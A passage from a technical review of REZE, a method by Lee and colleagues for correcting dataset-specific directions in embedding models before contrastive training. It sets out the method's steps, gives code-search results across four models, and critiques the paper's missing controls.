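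1. The original model embeds both texts of every positive pair, and REZE joins the two vectors into one.
2. It computes the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of these joined vectors, as in PCA whitening.
3. Along each eigenvector, it computes the average coordinate of each dataset and the median of these averages.
4. It flags directions in which the averages differ unusually, considering only the leading directions that together hold 99% of the variance.
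5. Along the flagged directions, it rescales the coordinates of datasets whose average is far from the median.
6. During contrastive training on the mixture, a penalty keeps the model's vectors close in direction to these corrected ones.

Suppose a dataset's average is 4, the median is 1, and the method tolerates a deviation of 1. At a shrinkage strength of 0.7, REZE multiplies the dataset's coordinates by 0.65, which moves the average to 2.6 but also reduces the differences between texts within the dataset. If the average is −4 and the median is −1, the published formula gives a factor of 1.35, which would move the dataset away from the median unless the clipping that Lee and colleagues mention prevents it.

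Because REZE uses only positive pairs, it could in principle tell the two worlds apart. In the instruction world, the share of useful passages that are polished is 80% at one site and 90% at the other, while the share that contain instructions is 75% at both. But real datasets also differ in subject, and averages don't show whether a difference comes from subject or style. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know in advance which differences are useful, and they rely on the contrastive loss to preserve the useful ones. REZE would also not detect a preference that all the datasets share equally.

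The table shows average NDCG@10 on three code-search datasets, with 1,000 examples for the final fine-tuning.

| Model | Fine-tuning only | Mixture, then fine-tuning | The same, then whitening | REZE, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.490 | 0.356 | 0.363 | 0.529 |
| ModernBERT | 0.559 | 0.516 | 0.507 | 0.571 |
| GTE | 0.522 | 0.549 | 0.567 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.463 | 0.182 | 0.223 | 0.525 |

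REZE has the highest score for all four models. (The last figure averages the published results for the three datasets, but the paper's own summary gives 0.456, slightly below fine-tuning alone.) On two finance re-ranking tasks, REZE gained at most 2.2 points over fine-tuning alone, and one of its eight results was slightly worse.

Whitening slightly improved code search for three of the four models but badly hurt performance on chemistry texts. In one classification task, it lowered E5's accuracy from 94% to 30%. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to estimating the covariances from very few texts, here at most 1,000 for 768 dimensions.

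Some of REZE's benefit may come simply from keeping the model close to its original state. Applying the same penalty without first rescaling the coordinates would test this, but Lee and colleagues report no such control. They also leave the original models' scores out of their main comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain is improvement over those models and how much is avoided damage. None of their tests compares documents that differ only in length, style or the position of the answer.
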